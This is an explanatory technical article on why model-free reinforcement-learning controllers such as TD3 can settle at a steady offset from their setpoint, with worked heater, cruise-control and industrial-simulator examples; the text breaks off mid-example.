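# Why a model-free reinforcement learning controller can settle away from its target

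## Setpoints, cost functions and how TD3 learns to control

A feedback controller measures a quantity in a physical system, compares it with a target value and adjusts an input to bring the two together. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots work this way. Engineers have mostly designed such controllers from equations that describe the system. Over the past decade researchers have also trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries inputs, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. These controllers can work very well, but some let the system settle at a fixed distance from the target and keep it there.

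Suppose an electric heater warms a room when it is 0 °C outdoors, and the room loses 0.1 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outdoor air. The controller is set to 20 °C. It warms the room to 19 °C, then turns the heater down to 1.9 kW and leaves it there. The heater now supplies heat as fast as the room loses it, so the room stays at 19 °C.

The 20 °C is the *setpoint*, the value at which the controller is meant to hold the measured quantity. The missing degree is the *offset*, or steady-state error. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, define it as the absolute difference between target and output as time goes to infinity, so a slow approach or a temporary overshoot doesn't count. The *holding control* is the constant input that keeps the system at the setpoint, here 2 kW. A controller that outputs anything else when the room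 is at 20 °C cannot keep it there, even if it warmed the room up well.

Training needs a number to improve, and the designer supplies one by writing a *cost function*. A common form adds a penalty for error to a penalty for effort:

$$c(x,u) = q\,(x-s)^2 + \rho\,u^2$$

Here $x$ is the state (the room temperature), $s$ is the setpoint and $u$ is the control (the heater power). The error weight $q$ and the control weight $\rho$ set how much a degree of error counts relative to a kilowatt of power. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the negative of this cost. Agyei and colleagues trained all their learned controllers on the negative of such a quadratic cost. In *Deep RL-Tuned Model-Free Adaptive Control for Lower-Limb Exoskeletons During Sit-to-Stand Transitions* (2026), the reward for a powered leg brace is the negative of a weighted sum of two squared tracking errors and the squared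 actuator effort.

A controller acts many times in a row, so the quantity to minimise is a sum over time,

$$J = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(x_t,u_t),$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later costs count for less. Agyei and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ on their chemical-reactor benchmark, with ten control steps per second. At that setting a cost ten seconds ahead counts for 37 percent of the same cost now, and a cost thirty seconds ahead for 5 percent. A system that rests forever at a cost of 1 per step accumulates a total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

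A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a control to each state. A *value function* $Q^{\pi}(x,u)$ is the discounted sum of rewards to expect after applying control $u$ in state $x$ and following the policy from then on. With $q = 1$ and no penalty on effort, the heater that rests at 19 °C has a value of −100 and one that rests at 20 °C has a value of 0. (Reinforcement-learning texts such as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, write $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action, so an $s$ in that literature is usually not a setpoint.)

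Control papers often simplify the algebra by measuring the state relative to the target. If the target is 20 degrees and $x$ is the number of degrees above 20, the setpoint becomes zero and the error penalty becomes $q\,x^2$. The same controller can then serve many targets, because its input is the distance from the target. For example, the TD3 controller that runs a building's heating and cooling in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) has 27 inputs, which include each zone's distance from its target. With this convention, a report that a controller "stabilises at a non-zero setpoint" describes a fault, because the system settled away from its target of zero.

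Shifting coordinates so that $x$ is zero at the target can make it easy to overlook the control needed to stay there. The shift doesn't change $u$, so the heater still needs 2 kW at the target. Some designers shift the control as well. Agyei and colleagues, who flew a 27-gram drone, supplied the thrust that cancels gravity (about 0.26 newtons) as a separate fixed term, so the learned controller handles only departures from hovering.

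### How TD3 trains a controller

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, or Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient. TD3 trains an *actor*, a neural network that serves as the policy, and two *critics*, networks that estimate the value function. Its predecessor, DDPG, had one critic, and most of TD3's changes address the effect of errors in the critics' estimates on the actor.

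At the start of each training step, the controller, or actor, observes the state $x$ and outputs $\pi_\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for its network weights. The program adds a little *exploration noise* to this output so that it also observes the effects of nearby controls. It then stores the state, the control, the reward $r$ and the next state $x'$ in a *replay buffer*, a large table of past experience. Fujimoto and colleagues kept all million steps of each run.

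Next the program draws a random batch of records from the buffer, 100 at a time in the original experiments, and computes for each the value that the critics ought to output:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i'}\bigl(x',\; \pi_{\phi'}(x') + \varepsilon\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma),\,-b,\,b\bigr)$$

The target value $y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of continuing from the next state. TD3 then adjusts the weights of the two critics, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, to reduce the mean squared difference between $y$ and each critic's estimate $Q_{\theta_i}(x,u)$. The primes mark copies of the networks, whose weights move 0.5 percent of the way towards the current weights at each update. Without these copies, the target would jump whenever the critics changed.

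The minimum in the formula guards against overestimation. Any learned critic has errors, some upward and some downward, and an actor trained to maximise the critic's estimates will drift towards controls that the critic overrates. The inflated estimates then enter the next round of targets. Fujimoto and colleagues measured this in DDPG by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns the policy earned over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were clearly too high. Taking the smaller of two estimates means that an upward error inflates the target only if it appears in both critics. This may push estimates too low instead, which Fujimoto and colleagues accept because the actor avoids underrated controls and so does not spread the error. This could be a problem for setpoint control, because if both critics underrate the holding control, the actor avoids it and only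 exploration noise can supply the data that would correct them.

The noise $\varepsilon$ in the formula serves a different purpose from exploration noise. It smooths the target value over a small range of controls, so that the actor cannot settle on a narrow spike in a critic's estimate, and it is never applied to the physical system. The original settings were a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipping at ±0.5.

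Last comes the actor, which changes only once for every two updates of the critics. This is the "delayed" in the name, and it gives the critics time to improve before the policy relies on them again. The actor moves in the direction that the first critic's slope indicates:

$$-\nabla_\phi J(\phi) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum \nabla_u Q_{\theta_1}(x,u)\Big|_{u=\pi_\phi(x)}\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(x)$$

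The sum runs over the $N$ records in the batch. The minus sign appears because $J$ is the cost here, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues use $J$ for the return to be maximised. The first factor is the estimated change in value from slightly more heat in this state. The second is the change in heat from a small change in each weight of the network. Their product gives the change in weights that increases the critic's value estimate. The actor therefore follows the slope at its current output, and a much better control further away has no influence unless the slope happens to lead there.

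In the 2018 experiments, TD3 matched or beat the other algorithms on nearly all of the seven simulated tasks, most of which involved walking or balancing. Removing the two-critic minimum cut the four-legged walker's average return from 4,185 to 850, but the two-legged runner did slightly better without it. These scores are total rewards, so they do not measure where a system comes to rest.

Agyei and colleagues compared TD3 with three other learning algorithms and a classical controller on a chemical reactor, two masses joined by a spring, the steering of an underwater vehicle, and a small drone tested in simulation and in flight. TD3's steady-state error was 0.00 in every standard test, including the real flights. In a harsher test of the underwater vehicle, with limits on the rudder, unmodelled dynamics and a constant disturbance, the error was 0.05 against a target of 10, about the size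 of the added measurement noise. So TD3 doesn't inherently produce an offset. However, Agyei and colleagues helped the controllers by including the accumulated past error in the state, which is a form of integral action (control that keeps adjusting until the error is zero).

Researchers have since applied TD3 to systems governed by partial differential equations (*Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, 2026) and to a laboratory twin rotor (*Control of a Twin Rotor using Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, 2025). The twin-rotor controller needed almost 3,000 training episodes before it held its reference angle, and it then also tracked an angle it had not trained on.

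TD3 is *model-free*, meaning that it learns from samples without being given the equations of motion. Each record in the replay buffer contains only a state, a control, a reward and the next state. Researchers usually train in a simulator that has the equations built in, but the algorithm receives only the simulator's output. Agyei and colleagues compared TD3 with a classical controller that minimised the same quadratic cost. Its designers computed that controller directly from the matrices that describe how the system responds, whereas TD3 had to find good controls from samples.

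The buffer also doesn't record what the designer intended. The setpoint can be an input, as in the building controller, but including it doesn't by itself make TD3 track it. Only the reward makes zero error preferable to one degree of error. If the reward is higher at 19 °C than at the setpoint, TD3 is designed to steer towards 19 °C.

### Global and local minima

A *global minimum* of the cost is a policy that no other available policy improves on. A *local minimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a better one exists further away. An algorithm that follows the slope of the cost can settle in a local minimum, just as a ball rolling downhill comes to rest in the valley where it started.

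TD3 can run into this problem because of the shape of its critic. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) observed that in tasks such as dexterous manipulation, the estimated value, plotted against the control, has several peaks or sudden jumps. An actor that follows the gradient uphill can get stuck on a lower peak. They ran several actors and used whichever control the critic rated highest. They also used simplified approximations of the critic that are easier to climb. The resulting actor found the best control more often.

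Even for controllers much simpler than a neural network, theory gives little guarantee that training will reach the lowest cost. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) studies controllers that multiply the available measurements by a fixed matrix of gains. The paper proves that its method lowers the cost at every step and reaches a point where the slope is nearly zero, but not that the cost there is close to the lowest possible. The set of gains that keep the system stable may consist of separate regions, and the cost has many saddle points, where the slope is zero but the cost is not at a minimum.

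Randomness in training can help a controller avoid settling away from its target. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) suggests that noisy gradient estimates could explain why reinforcement learning often avoids poor local minima in practice. How far TD3's exploration noise helps with an offset probably depends on the system. Fujimoto and colleagues drew the noise independently at each step. In a slow system such as a heated room, random increases and decreases in power mostly cancel out before the temperature changes, so the replay buffer may contain few records of the room staying at 20 °C.

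Repeating the training from different random starting weights gives a partial check on whether a run has found the global minimum. If one run ends with a clearly lower cost than another, the worse run did not find it. That run may be in a local minimum or may have stopped too early, and the learning curve does not reliably show which. Agreement between all the runs is only limited evidence that they found the global minimum, since they may all have missed the same lower-cost solution.

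### Comparing the two costs

The cause of an offset can't be identified from the offset alone. A room that settles at 19 °C looks the same whether the written cost is lowest there or the training went wrong. If the resting policy has a lower written cost than a policy that reaches the setpoint, the cost function is at fault. Otherwise, the fault is in the learning or the form of the controller.

*Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Ng, applies this old machine learning test to a helicopter controller that was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and flies much worse than a human pilot. The designer could improve the simulator, change the cost or change the learning algorithm, and a wrong guess wastes months. Ng first asks whether the controller flies well in simulation and badly in reality, in which case the problem is the simulator. Otherwise,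 he compares the cost of the human's flying with the cost of the controller's. If the human's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If the human's cost is equal or higher even though the human flies better, minimising that cost does not produce good flying.

The heater shows how the answer can change while the behaviour stays the same. Take an error weight of $q = 0.19$ and a control weight of $\rho = 1$, with power in kilowatts:

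| Resting temperature | Power needed | Cost per step, $\rho = 1$ | Cost per step, $\rho = 0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 °C | 1.9 kW | 0.19 + 3.61 = 3.80 | 0.19 |
| 20 °C | 2.0 kW | 0 + 4.00 = 4.00 | 0 |

With the effort penalty, the cost function is lower at 19 °C than at 20 °C, so even a perfect optimiser would leave the room at 19 °C, and more training or a better algorithm would not close the gap. Whether this counts as specification gaming, meaning a good score on the written objective without the intended result, is a separate question. Without the effort penalty, the cost function is zero when the room rests at 20 °C, so a controller that stays at 19 °C has failed to find a better policy.

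The comparison has to use the cost that the algorithm was minimising, with the same discount factor, and both policies must start from the same states. Comparing only the costs at rest can be misleading, because moving from 19 to 20 °C takes extra power now and brings its benefit later. A low discount factor may shrink that benefit until staying at 19 °C has the lower total discounted cost. It also makes sense to switch off exploration noise for the test, as Fujimoto and colleagues did in their evaluations.

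If a policy reaches the setpoint at a lower cost than the learned one, this proves that the learned policy was not the best available. If the comparison policy costs more, the cost function may be at fault, but the result depends on which policy was chosen. A controller that overshoots and wastes power on its way to 20 °C may cost more than the one resting at 19 °C, even if a smoother controller would cost less than either. To attribute the error to the cost function with confidence, one needs the lowest-cost policy that reaches the setpoint, or something close to it, and that is easiest to find when the equations of the system are known. Both faults can also be present together. If a heater rests at 17 °C under the weights in the table, its cost function favours 19 °C rather than the setpoint, and its learned policy does not reach 19 °C either.

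If the cost function does not explain the offset, the next step, before attributing it to the learning, is to check whether any policy the controller can represent would hold the setpoint under the test conditions. Suppose the actor's only input is the room temperature, and at 20 °C it always outputs 2 kW. On a day when it is −10 °C outdoors, the room needs 3 kW to stay at 20 °C, so it cools until heat in and heat out balance at a lower temperature. No choice of weights can hold 20 °C both on this day and on a milder one that needs 2 kW, because the actor can output only one power at a given room temperature. It would need another input, such as an outdoor temperature reading or a record of past error.

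## A cruise controller that stops short because its cost says so

A car on a flat road slows down when the driver releases the accelerator, so holding any speed takes a constant push. If the cost function penalises that push, the speed with the lowest cost is a little below the one the driver asked for. *Safety-Constrained Optimal Control and Hamiltonian-Gradient Learning for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Kounatidis and Malikopoulos, 2026) reports this effect in a small mobile robot whose controller had learned the best policy for its cost function. The system is simple enough that we can work out by hand where the robot should come to rest, and why.

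### The cheapest resting point

Take a system (control engineers call it a *plant*) with a single state:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,x + u$$

For a car, $x$ is the speed, $u$ is the push from the engine and $a$ is the rate at which the speed decays when the engine is off. The running cost per unit of time is $q(x-s)^2 + \rho u^2$.

"At rest" here means that $x$ has stopped changing, so a car at constant speed counts. Then $dx/dt = 0$ and $u = a x$. Substituting this into the running cost gives a cost that depends only on where the system rests:

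$$c(x) = q\,(x-s)^2 + \rho a^2 x^2$$

The derivative, $2q(x-s) + 2\rho a^2 x$, is zero at

$$x^{*} = \frac{q\,s}{q + \rho a^2}.$$

With $a = q = s = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the cheapest resting point is $1/1.1 = 0.909$. The cost there is 0.0083 for the error and 0.0826 for the effort, or 0.0909 per unit of time. Resting at the setpoint costs 0.1. A perfect optimiser therefore stops 9 percent short. (The heater in the previous section follows the same formula: $a = 0.1$, $q = 0.19$, $\rho = 1$ and $s = 20$ give 19 °C.)

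Making $\rho$ small shrinks the offset but never removes it. The error penalty has zero slope at the setpoint, so resting a small distance $\varepsilon$ below it adds only $q\varepsilon^2$ to that penalty, while reducing the effort penalty by roughly $2\rho a^2 s\,\varepsilon$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the reduction is larger than the increase. In the example, resting at 0.99 adds 0.0001 to the error penalty and takes 0.0020 off the effort penalty.

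The offset depends on the two weights only through their ratio, so doubling both changes nothing. It is also proportional to the setpoint, so a controller that stops 0.09 short of 1 stops 0.18 short of 2 and reaches 0 exactly. The offset also depends on the plant. If $a$ doubles to 2, the same weights put the resting point at 0.714 for a setpoint of 1.

The offset vanishes when $a = 0$, because the plant then stays wherever it is without control. An example is a cart with position $x$ and velocity $u$. Holding the cart at the setpoint takes no control effort, so an effort penalty gives the controller no reason to stop it anywhere else.

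### How discounting changes the offset

A system that rests at 0.909 incurs a cost of 0.0909 per unit of time, so its total cost over unlimited time is infinite, as is the total for every other resting point. Nguyen (2025), in *Approximate Solution Methods for the Average Reward Criterion in Optimal Tracking Control*, points out that the sum diverges even when the error goes to zero, because the control needed to hold the target does not go to zero. Discounting makes the total finite. In continuous time it multiplies the cost at time $t$ by $e^{-\delta t}$, where $\delta$ is the *discount rate*. A discount factor $\gamma$ per step of length $\Delta t$ corresponds to $\delta = -\ln(\gamma)/\Delta t$. Agyei and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 at ten steps per second, which is a rate of about 0.1 per second.

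To find the discounted resting point, suppose the system rests at $x$ with control $u = ax$. Now raise the state by a small amount $\varepsilon$, hold it there for a short time $h$ and let it fall back. Ignoring squares of small quantities, this detour changes the total cost in four ways:

- The extra push that raises the state costs $2\rho u\,\varepsilon$.
- Holding the higher state takes $a\varepsilon$ more control, which costs $2\rho u\,a\varepsilon h$.
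- Letting the state fall back saves $2\rho u\,\varepsilon$ of effort, but this saving comes $h$ later, so discounting reduces it to $2\rho u\,\varepsilon(1-\delta h)$.
- The error penalty falls by $2q(s-x)\,\varepsilon h$ while the state is higher.

At the best resting point neither this detour nor its reverse lowers the cost, so the changes must cancel:

$$q\,(s-x) = \rho\,u\,(a+\delta)$$

Substituting $u = ax$ and solving for $x$ gives

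$$x_\delta = \frac{q\,s}{q + \rho a\,(a+\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and the other numbers as before, the system rests at $1/1.12 = 0.893$, and the offset grows from 0.091 to 0.107.

| Control weight $\rho$ | Offset, no discounting | Offset, $\delta = 0.2$ | Offset if $a = 0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0 |
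| 10 | 0.909 | 0.923 | 0 |

(The first three columns use $a = q = s = 1$.)

Resting at 0.893 incurs a cost of 0.0912 per unit of time, slightly more than resting at 0.909. An optimiser that discounts future costs still stays at 0.893, because the effort of climbing to 0.909 would add more to the total discounted cost than the lower resting cost would take away.

The last column of the table holds for any discount rate. *Distributed Linear Quadratic Optimal Control* (2019) shows that the optimal discounted control for a plant with $a = 0$ is a fixed negative multiple of the distance from the target. The control is zero at the target, so the system can stay there. For plants in general, the paper guarantees only that the error multiplied by a decaying exponential goes to zero, which is also true of a constant offset.

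Asadi and Heydari (2020), in *Near optimal tracking control of a class of nonlinear systems*, attribute this kind of steady-state error to the cost function rather than to disturbances or an inaccurate model, and add that discounting makes it worse. The second claim is true for plants that slow down by themselves, but it fails for their own example, the unstable plant $dx/dt = x + u$ with a target of 2 and equal weights. They state that it rests at 1. With $a = -1$, the formula above gives $2/(2-\delta)$, which approaches 1 only as the discount rate approaches zero. At $\delta = 0.2$ the plant rests at 1.11, so mild discounting brings it closer to the target. This plant runs away upwards unless the control holds it down. Letting it rise saves effort now and requires extra effort later, which discounting gives less weight.

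Zanon and Gros (2021) prove in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* that, for a broad class of nonlinear systems, the best resting point in general depends on the discount factor. In their scalar example, the published equations give a best resting point of 0.50 without discounting and about 0.59 as the discount factor approaches zero.

Discounting can have a much larger effect when a system has several places to rest. In *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, Grüne and Krügel (2021) studied a system that moves by $u$ at each step, under a cost with local minima at −0.85 and 1.03. The second minimum is lower, but the system has to pass through a region of higher cost to reach it. Starting from −0.8, the optimal policy crossed that region within three steps when the discount factor was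 well above 0.67, and stayed near the first minimum when it was 0.67 or below. When they added a large enough penalty on movement, the system stayed near its starting point even at a discount factor of about 0.95. An observer would probably suspect that training had got stuck, although the policy is optimal for the discounted cost.

### A robot that learned to drive below its reference speed

Kounatidis and Malikopoulos ran their cruise-control experiment on a LIMO, a small wheeled robot. Its speed $v$ follows

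$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{k\,u - v}{\tau},$$

with a gain of $k = 1.2$ and a time constant of $\tau = 0.5$ seconds. At constant speed $v = 1.2\,u$, so holding the reference speed of 0.6 m/s takes a command of 0.5. The cost to minimise was

$$J = \int_0^\infty e^{-0.3t}\left[\,2\,(v - v_{\text{ref}})^2 + 0.5\,u^2\,\right]dt.$$

In the notation used so far, $q = 2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.3$ per second. Kounatidis and Malikopoulos chose a discounted cost because the non-zero holding command would otherwise make the integral infinite.

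The plant was partly software. A filter with exactly this equation turned the controller's command into a speed instruction, which the robot followed. The researchers therefore knew $k$ and $\tau$ and could calculate the best policy in advance, but the learning algorithm had to work without them.

The algorithm learns the slope of a quantity called the *Hamiltonian*, which is the running cost plus the rate at which the expected future cost is changing. Write $e = v - v_{\text{ref}}$ for the speed error, $V(e)$ for the future cost from there, and $b = k/\tau$ for the effect of the command on acceleration. The slope of the Hamiltonian with respect to the command is $2\rho u + b\,V'(e)$. The best command makes this slope zero:

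$$u = -\frac{b\,V'(e)}{2\rho}$$

So the algorithm needs only the product $b\,V'(e)$, not $k$ and $\tau$ separately. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, this product is a straight line in $e$, which takes two numbers to describe.

Training starts from a policy that already keeps the robot stable. The algorithm adds a small exploration signal to the command and records the accumulated cost and the change in speed over each window of 0.1 seconds. It fits five numbers to these records by least squares, three for the future cost and two for the straight line. It then computes a new policy from the line and continues without resetting the robot's speed. Once the numbers stop changing, it removes the exploration signal.

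The learned policy for the 0.6 m/s reference converged to

$$u = -1.30\,e + 0.29.$$

At zero error this policy commands 0.29, but holding 0.6 m/s requires 0.5. A robot travelling at 0.6 m/s therefore slows down, and the first term increases the command as it does. At 0.5 m/s the command is $0.13 + 0.29 = 0.42$, which is just enough to hold that speed.

Kounatidis and Malikopoulos plot the measured speed and call the offset small, but they don't give its value. Their parameters imply a resting speed of 0.50 m/s, about 17 percent below the reference. Rescaling $u$ to absorb the gain makes $a = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5/2.4^2 = 0.087$, and the formula from the hand calculation then gives the same speed. Without discounting, the formula gives 0.51 m/s, so the effort penalty accounts for most of the gap and discounting for about a tenth of it.

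The discounting share would grow if someone reused a standard discount factor of 0.99 from another project. The robot's controller acts every 0.01 seconds, so its discount rate corresponds to a factor of 0.997 per step. At this speed, a factor of 0.99 would mean a rate of about 1 per second and a resting speed near 0.48 m/s.

In one continuous run, the robot learned a policy for a reference of 0.6 m/s, learned another for a reference of zero, and then repeated both references with the stored policies. The policy for the zero reference was $u = -1.30\,e$, with no constant term. Standing still needs no command, so the resting point that minimizes the cost is the reference itself. With the same robot, weights and algorithm, an offset appeared only when holding the reference required a non-zero control.

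To check that learning had converged, Kounatidis and Malikopoulos calculated the optimal policy from the plant equations and compared it with the learned one. Both learned coefficients settled at their optimal values. The learned slope of the Hamiltonian also matched the calculated slope, and both were zero once exploration had ended. The learned slope alone would be weak evidence, because the algorithm computes each policy by setting its own estimate of that slope to zero. But the match with the independently calculated coefficients rules out a learning failure.

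They conclude that the optimal policy "can intentionally settle slightly below the reference", so an offset can remain even when learning succeeds. The problem was easy, however, because the best policy was a straight line and the algorithm searched only among straight lines. TD3 has to train several neural networks and might fail to find this policy, but with this cost the same resting speed would still be optimal.

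Another experiment in the same paper shows a different obstacle. Kounatidis and Malikopoulos penalised acceleration instead of the command, so driving steadily at the reference speed of 0.6 m/s would incur no penalty. But they limited the command to 0.4, and with a gain of 1.4 the highest possible steady speed was 0.56 m/s. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, optimisation cannot hold a system at a target if no available control can keep it there. The designer has to change the target or accept an error.

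### When a small offset is a fair price

A designer could defend the robot's offset by arguing that the cost function includes effort because effort matters, and that the controller found the best balance. With the published parameters, the cost is 0.107 per second when the robot settles at 0.50 m/s and 0.125 per second when it settles at 0.6 m/s. The squared command is about 30 percent lower at the lower speed. On this view, the offset is like a driver's reasonable choice to go slightly slower to save fuel.

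This is a good defence when the weights are real prices. If a building's owner has decided what a degree of comfort is worth in electricity, 19 °C may be what she wants. Zanon and Gros distinguish *tracking* control, which penalises distance from a given reference, from *economic* control, which optimises a performance measure directly. Economic control has no setpoint to miss, because the optimisation determines where the system settles. Asadi and Heydari accept an offset in economic optimisation, but not in a controller meant to reach a target.

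The defence is weaker when the designer added the effort penalty for some other reason. Designers often add it to avoid violent control movements, or because the mathematics requires a positive $\rho$ (the robot's policy formula divides by it). A weight chosen for smooth control also determines how far from its target the system settles, even though nobody decided that this distance was acceptable. The robot's penalty applied to a command inside the software, and Kounatidis and Malikopoulos did not measure whether the lower command saved energy.

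The offset is also not a reasonable trade when the setpoint is a requirement. Saving electricity does not justify keeping a vaccine refrigerator two degrees too warm. And an offset that is acceptable in one situation may be too large in another, because it grows with the setpoint and with $a$. Even in this simple linear model, a cruise controller that settles 2 km/h short at 50 km/h settles 4 km/h short at 100 km/h.

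The saving in effort does not justify the part of the offset that comes from discounting, because the robot settles at a speed where the cost per second is slightly higher than at the undiscounted optimum. If the designer introduced the discount rate only to make the integral finite, this extra offset does not serve the designer's goals.

To bring the robot within 1 percent of its reference, Kounatidis and Malikopoulos would have had to cut the control weight on $u^2$ from 0.5 to about 0.025. The best policy would then respond about six times as strongly to a speed error, and it would amplify errors in the speed measurement by the same factor.

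The alternative is to penalise only departures from the holding control, using $\rho(u - as)^2$, so that resting at the setpoint has the lowest cost. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) recommends keeping this reference input in the cost to avoid an unnecessary offset. Nguyen gets a similar result by penalising any difference from the cost of resting at the setpoint, so that the total is infinite even if the controller settles at a point with a lower cost. Both methods require the designer to know the holding control. For the robot, that means knowing the gain $k$, one of the numbers its learning algorithm was designed not to need.

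## An industrial process simulator on which some TD3 runs end at the wrong value

The robot in the previous section settled short of its reference because it had learned the best policy for its cost function. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a TD3 controller that did not learn the best policy for its cost function. It settled at 100, although the cost function strongly favoured the target of 70. Other runs with the same algorithm, cost function and settings reached the target.

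### The task and the 50 runs

Gu and colleagues used the Industrial Benchmark, a free simulator that Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*. Hein and colleagues built it to be difficult in the same ways as a gas or wind turbine, with delayed effects, noise and hidden variables, but it doesn't model a particular machine.

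The simulator has three adjustable quantities, velocity, gain and shift, which each range from 0 to 100. At every step the controller outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which raise or lower velocity by up to 1, gain by up to 10 and shift by up to 5.75. Gu and colleagues treated velocity as the output of the process, comparable to a factory's production rate, and gave the controller the task of raising it from 50 to 70 and holding it there. Because the controller's numbers are changes to the three quantities, it holds velocity constant by outputting zero for velocity.

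The original benchmark had no such target. Its "setpoint" is an outside condition, such as the load on a power plant, and its reward penalises only energy consumption and wear. Gu and colleagues added a tracking term, which gives the cost per step

$$c = \left(\frac{s-x}{10}\right)^2 + 0.005\,C + 0.005\,F,$$

where $x$ is the output, $s = 70$ is the setpoint, $C$ is consumption and $F$ is fatigue (the benchmark's name for wear). They chose the small weights so that consumption and fatigue would act as tie-breakers between policies that track the setpoint equally well.

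Gu and colleagues trained 50 controllers with each of three algorithms: TD3, its predecessor DDPG, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which draws its controls at random from a learned distribution. Each controller began with 10,000 steps of random controls and then trained for 25,000 steps. They evaluated each one on a single episode of 200 steps.

The best TD3 runs moved smoothly to 70 and stayed there, with the gain control held at −1 and the shift control at +1. Gu and colleagues also plot a DDPG run, which swung between extreme controls and never settled, and a SAC run, which reached 70 after some wandering. Across the 50 runs, the total rewards of TD3 and DDPG fell into two groups, one high and one very low. Gu and colleagues don't report how many runs were in each group.

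The paper plots one failed TD3 run, the fiftieth, in which the output went to its upper limit of 100 and stayed there. It attributes this to a local optimum and argues that TD3's deterministic policy prevented it from exploring its way out.

### Comparing the cost at 70 and at 100

Gu and colleagues don't give the reward of the failed run, but the benchmark's published equations are enough for an estimate. Leaving out noise and delays,

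$$C \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{2s + 4x + 2.5g}{100}\right), \qquad F \le \frac{30000}{5x+100} - 0.01\,g^2,$$

where $g$ is the gain. Consumption also includes a calibration penalty, which depends on the shift but not on the output, so it cancels out of the comparison. With the gain at 0, where the best TD3 runs drove it, the costs per step are:

| Term | Resting at 70 | Resting at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
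| Tracking error | 0 | 9.00 |
| Consumption | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| Fatigue (upper bound) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.67 | 10.36 |

Only fatigue favours the higher output, and its effect is far too small to matter. The output can rise by at most 1 per step, so a run that climbs straight from 50 to 100 spends 150 of its 200 steps at the limit. The tracking error over those steps alone adds 1,350 to the cost. The best TD3 run had a total reward of −204.92, a cost of about 205 for the whole episode. The cost function therefore cannot explain why the failed run settled 30 units too high.

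It does explain a much smaller offset, for the same reason as with the cruise controller. Under these equations, the resting point with the smallest penalty is about 69.5.

The comparison shows that a better policy was available, but not that the failed policy was in a local optimum. The cost of resting at a given output falls steadily from 100 to 69.5, with no local minimum in between. So if something trapped the controller, it was in the critic's estimates or in the actor.

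### The hybrid controller

Gu and colleagues used the best TD3 run to improve a conventional controller. They fixed the gain and shift controls at the values TD3 had found, −1 and +1, and let a PID controller adjust the output. PID controllers, the industry standard, respond to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. This one used only the first two, and Gu and colleagues tried 100 combinations of its settings.

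The hybrid scored −203.46. An ordinary PID controller, with gain and shift left at their starting values, also reached 70 but scored only −291.56. The hybrid avoids the split between good and bad runs because its final form involves no further neural-network training, although building it requires one successful TD3 run. Gu and colleagues describe its score as statistically identical to the best TD3 score but don't report a test. A gap of 1.5 points on a noisy simulator is probably too small to rank the two.

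Most of the improvement over the ordinary PID controller seems to come from lowering the gain. If the gain starts at 50, as in earlier experiments that Hein and colleagues describe, lowering it to 0 cuts the consumption penalty at an output of 70 from 1.16 to 0.33 per step, while fatigue rises by at most 0.13.

The shift setting looks like a mistake. A constant control of +1 drives the shift from 50 to its limit of 100 in nine steps. Hein and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the best policy keeps the shift oscillating, and the best constant values lie in a narrow "safe zone". For a setpoint of 70, the centre of that zone is at a shift of 58, according to the equations. With the shift at 100, the calibration penalty reaches its maximum after about 20 steps and stays there. Under the weights that Gu and colleagues chose, this subtracts about 0.15 points per step, or roughly 27 of the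 205 points that the best TD3 run lost.

Even the successful runs probably didn't find the global minimum. They held the output at 70 but pushed the shift to its upper limit, where the benchmark's equations penalize it heavily. This error is harder to notice than a wrong output, because the shift has no target. Searching a few constant values of gain and shift alongside the PID settings might have found a better hybrid without TD3, but Gu and colleagues didn't try this.

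### How a deterministic actor gets stuck

TD3 adjusts its actor by following the slope of the critic's estimate at the actor's current output. Suppose that in some state the critic's estimate for a control $u$ between −1 and 1 is

$$Q(u) = \max\left\{\,0.5-(u+0.6)^2,\;\; 1-4(u-0.7)^2\,\right\}.$$

This curve has a low peak of 0.5 at $u=-0.6$ and a high peak of 1 at $u=0.7$, with a valley between them at about $u=0.18$.

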